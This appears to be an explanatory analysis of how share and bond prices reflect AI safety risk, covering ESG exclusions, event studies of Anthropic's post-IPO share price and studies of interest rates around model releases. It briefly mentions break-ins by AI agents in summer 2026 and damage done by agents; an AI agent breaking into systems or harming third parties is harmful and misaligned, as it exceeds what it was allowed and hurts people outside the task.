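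Investors who object to emissions from data centres have mostly kept their shares and asked for reports. Trillium, a sustainable investment firm, led the climate proposal at Alphabet. Local opposition may have more effect than votes on such proposals. According to Ellmen, more than 500 US municipalities have blocked or restricted new data centres.

**Weapons and human rights.** In 2024 Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, sold its shares in Palantir over the company's work for Israel. Palantir sells AI software to armies and governments but does not train frontier models. Norway's sovereign wealth fund faced a similar question about much larger holdings. In November 2025 the country's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, partly because the government feared the fund might have to sell its shares in some of the world's largest technology companies.

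Anthropic is hard to classify under a fund's weapons rule. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, but it has supplied Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir. A fund could exclude Anthropic for supplying those agencies, even if another fund approved of the refusal.

In 2019 S&P removed Facebook, now Meta, from its main ESG index of large US companies because of poor scores related to privacy and governance. Funds that followed the index had to sell its shares. An index provider could remove an AI developer on similar grounds if its board had no power over its founder, though the Facebook decision had nothing to do with advanced AI.

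A fund would struggle to write an exclusion rule for catastrophic risk. It can exclude a coal company by checking how much revenue comes from coal, but no comparable figure exists for the danger from AI models. The Future of Life Institute's grades are one possible substitute. A rule against companies graded F would exclude SpaceX because of xAI. It would also exclude DeepSeek and Mistral, but they are privately held and most funds could not buy them. The rule would still allow Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even though their more capable models might be more dangerous.

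At Anthropic and SpaceX, investors may have more influence by refusing to buy new shares or bonds when the company needs money than by voting the shares they already own. Investors often justify keeping shares in a company they dislike by saying that owners can vote for change, but that argument is weak at these two companies.

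## What share and bond prices show about AI safety risk

Prices can reflect the views of investors who never answer surveys or write to companies. If enough investors think an incident has made a developer less valuable, they sell and the share price falls. Economists use event studies to separate this kind of fall from the market's ordinary movements.

### How an event study works

An economist first estimates how the share would have moved without the event. The usual method compares the share's past daily returns with the market's and fits a straight line:

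Expected return = α + β × market return

Abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here α is the share's typical return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. *The Price of Permission* (2026), for example, estimates both from trading between 250 and 30 days before the event, so that the event cannot affect them.

Suppose a developer's shares have an α of zero and a β of 1.5. The market falls by 2% on the day of an incident, and the shares fall by 8%. The expected return was −3%, so the abnormal return is −5%. If the abnormal returns on the next two days are −1% and +0.5%, the cumulative abnormal return over the three-day window is −5.5%.

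A short window can miss news that leaked early or that investors took time to understand. A long window includes unrelated news, such as an earnings report. The calculation cannot separate the effects of this news from those of the event, because an abnormal return is the part of the price change that the regression line does not explain, whatever caused it. *Improving Regression-based Event Study Analysis Using a Topological Machine-learning Method* (2019) lists this as a basic drawback.

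### The day Anthropic announced a delay

Anthropic's shares closed at $91.88 on Friday 27 November 2026. The following Monday, Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares closed at $106.45, according to AktienCheck's *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The 15.9% rise added about $190 billion to the company's market value.

The expected return is harder to find because the shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, far too few to estimate α and β. The table therefore shows results for an assumed α of zero and several invented values for β and the market's return.

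| Market return | β | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2% | 1.5 | −3% | 18.9% |
| 0% | 1.5 | 0% | 15.9% |
| +2% | 1.5 | +3% | 12.9% |
| +2% | 2.5 | +5% | 10.9% |

The rise was unusually large under all of these assumptions, but the delay may have had little to do with it. Around the same day, MSCI added Anthropic to its main world indexes, which obliges some index funds to buy the shares. An analyst at GF Securities forecast strong sales growth, and Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind encryption. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut* reports that the investment bank Baird also began covering the company on the Monday, with a price target of $125. AktienCheck thinks investors took the delay as a sign of strength, but the delay might equally have lowered the share price by 3% while everything else raised it by 19%.

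The delay was also partly expected. On the day of the listing, Amodei had promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors who believed him had already allowed for some delays, and an event study measures only the response to unexpected news. Minute-by-minute prices might separate the effects of the announcements if they came at different times of day.

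### Published studies of AI incidents and rules

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) examined AI incidents at five US financial companies and found an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04%. With only five companies, one collapse could produce much of that average. If four had lost 5% each, for example, the fifth would have had to lose about 85%. The industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days, which is smaller than many ordinary daily movements.

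Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied a much larger sample of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies, and also found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Both studies cover companies whose own AI services went wrong, so the company whose share price was studied was usually the one that lost customers or money. If an attacker uses a developer's model against a hospital, however, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients.

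*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* examined share returns around the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. Companies that had a larger presence in the EU and were also hiring AI staff faster earned higher returns. Investors may have expected those companies to cope with the new rules better than their competitors. If so, a strict safety law could raise a well-prepared developer's share price even while it raised everyone's costs.

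Other studies measure how investors respond to more capable AI, which is not necessarily more dangerous. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares shares that are more and less sensitive to AI developments around model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looks at three pieces of Anthropic news from early 2026. Around 24 February, shares fell most at companies whose revenue Anthropic's tools most directly threatened. Trading roughly doubled in both service companies' shares and the comparison group, so heavy trading alone is poor evidence that investors were reacting to the news.

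On 24 February Anthropic also rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its broad commitment to hold back dangerous models. Anyone testing whether investors cared about the weaker policy would have to separate its effect from that of the product news moving the same shares that day.

No published event study appears to cover the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price at the time. A researcher could study their investors' shares instead, but the effect would be faint. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 21% after $107.3 billion IPO breaks record* reports that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic. If an incident cut Anthropic's value by 10% from the $1.1 trillion at which it later listed, Amazon's stake would lose about $16 billion. Amazon is worth roughly $2 trillion, so its shares should fall by about 0.8%, which is hard to distinguish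 from an ordinary daily movement.

### How buyers responded to Anthropic's warnings

Investors paid $83 a share for Anthropic despite its warnings of catastrophe, and the price reached $115.10 on the first day of trading, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The table lists the main prices since the sale.

| Date in 2026 | Price | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 (offer) | Worries about AI valuations and the departure of Nvidia's chief executive |
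| 19 November | $97.17 (close) | S&P 500 fell 2%, Nasdaq 2.3% |
| 24 November | Below $83.00 (close) | Fears of an AI bubble |
| 25 November | $73.85 (day's low) | Fears of an AI bubble |
| 30 November | $106.45 (close) | Training delay, MSCI indexes, analysts' forecasts |
| 4 December | $126.00 (close) | Report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets |

None of these prices measures the effect of the warnings. Anthropic published them on 26 October, before it had a public share price, so there is no earlier price to compare with $83. By the first day of trading, the warnings were more than three weeks old, and investors had no new reason to react to them. The filing also can't explain why the shares fell to $73.85 and then rose 71% in little more than a week, because its text did not change in that time.

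Other causes explain the price movements better. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were on sale, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), and Mint reports that more than half of the institutions that bid received none. Some of those left without shares probably bought on the first morning. Banks also commonly set the offer price of a new share below what investors will pay, so a first-day rise is normal.

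Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* mentions two possible reasons for the fall: doubts about whether an unprofitable company can keep growing so fast, and competition from cheaper open-source tools. WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record* adds the $900 billion of spending commitments and a possible regulatory crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress. Only the possible crackdown has much to do with safety, and voters' worries about jobs could cause one too. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?* (2026) cites analysts' recommendations, the MSCI indexes and the encryption research as reasons for the recovery.

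The $83 price shows only that buyers did not think the warnings made the shares worthless. Without the risk, they might have paid $90 for the same company, or $83.50, so the price alone does not show how much they discounted the shares for it. Baird wrote that Anthropic embodied both the boldest dreams and the deepest fears about AI, and still recommended the shares.

### Looking for catastrophe in interest rates

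Because a share price depends on many things about one company, some economists have looked instead at long-term interest rates, which depend on what people expect for the whole economy. They were looking for signs that investors expect AI to transform the world or end it.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set out the reasoning. If people expect to be much richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If they expect to be dead, they also have less reason to save. Lenders become scarcer in both cases, so real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should rise. In the simplest version of the model:

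Real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (γ × expected growth)

Impatience is people's preference for spending sooner, and γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no chance of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked government bonds from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, some going back to 1985. They also used inflation forecasts from 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. But real rates were low when they first made the argument online. The US 10-year real rate was 1.6%, and in 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly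 wrong.

Low interest rates are much stronger evidence against a near-certain transformation than against a 10% chance of catastrophe. The table applies the same simple model to a 30-year bond.

| What investors expect | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 2% growth and no chance of extinction | 3.0% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years | 3.4% |
| The same, with a 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year after year 20 | 3.3% |
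| Certainty that growth jumps to 30% a year after year 20 | 11.6% |

A 10% chance of extinction adds less than half a percentage point to real interest rates, which move by that much for many other reasons. The US 10-year real rate rose by more than 2.5 points in 2022 alone. A rise would also be hard to interpret, because hope of fast growth and fear of extinction both push rates up.

Other economists doubt that rates would rise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on what growth lets people buy. Someone who expects to own ten identical cars has little use for more money, but someone who expects to be able to buy a cure for ageing may want to save for it. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to Marginal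 Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In such a model, the gains go mostly to people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets bond prices may become poorer.

### What happens to bonds when a new model appears

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at changes in interest rates, which avoids having to judge whether rates are too low. The latest version, from July 2026, studies US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The simple model predicts that yields would rise if a release made explosive growth or extinction seem more likely.

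To check whether this was luck, the economists repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds. For 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, which most economists would not accept as evidence.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, moved their date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, but showed no clear change around the 13 where it moved later. Bond investors therefore seem to respond to AI progress, though the study cannot show what they fear or hope for.

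If investors' views on extreme outcomes explained the whole fall, each release would have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction, or of a world with unlimited plenty, by about 0.1 percentage points, for a total of 2.9 points over 30 releases. Their estimate would have had to start at 2.9% a year or more, which is at least about 26% over a decade, unless other news raised it in between. Buyers of government bonds are unlikely to have put the chance that high in 2022.

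The paper also runs a more direct test by comparing ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds. Both would become worthless after extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction should move their prices by the same proportion. But their relative price changed at maturities of nine years and longer, so the probability of extinction cannot fully explain the price changes.

Lustig, Kung and Paron propose in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would bring the US government more tax revenue and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi answer that the price of insurance against a US default showed no such pattern. PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, suggests in *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* that AI may make people save more as a precaution. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that bond yields fell around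 the release of closed models but rose around the release of models that anyone can download.

The results for companies are weaker still. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares responded clearly to the releases. The extra yield on corporate bonds rose around the disappointing releases but not around the impressive ones, the reverse of what we would expect if lenders feared that more advanced AI would ruin many borrowers. But the S&P 500 and the bond yields are averages across hundreds of companies, few of which build AI models.

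### Why prices might respond so little

Investors may think the risk is low. Prices are consistent with that belief, but also with a risk that most people would call serious. In the earlier example of a company worth 20 times its annual profit, a 0.5% yearly chance of ruin lowers the value by about 9%, to 18.2 times profit. Analysts disagree by more than that about ordinary matters. PitchBook valued Anthropic at $79 a share, and buyers paid 23% more on the first day.

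Even a sharp change in the risk would be hard to detect with an event study. If an incident doubled the yearly chance of ruin from 0.5% to 1%, the shares should fall by about 8%. Suppose Anthropic's abnormal returns typically vary by five percentage points a day, which is modest compared with its first weeks of trading. A one-day fall would then have to exceed about 10% to be statistically significant, so the study could miss the 8% fall even if investors responded correctly. Averaging returns across many such incidents would make the effect easier to detect.

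Investors may also believe in the danger but expect other people to bear most of the harm. This must be at least part of the explanation, because limited liability caps shareholders' losses whatever they believe. A small fall in the share price after an incident is therefore weak evidence that the incident did little harm to the public.

Share and bond prices can barely reflect the risk of extinction, because it affects every investment alike. An investor who expected extinction could bet that interest rates would rise, but would profit only if other investors came to expect it too while there was still time to spend the money.

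A court ruling could help show whether investors think the risk is low or expect others to bear it. Suppose a court decided that developers must pay for damage done by their AI agents. The ruling would not make the agents more dangerous that day. If developers' shares fell sharply and no other news explained the fall, investors must have thought such damage was likely enough to matter and had expected someone else to pay for it.
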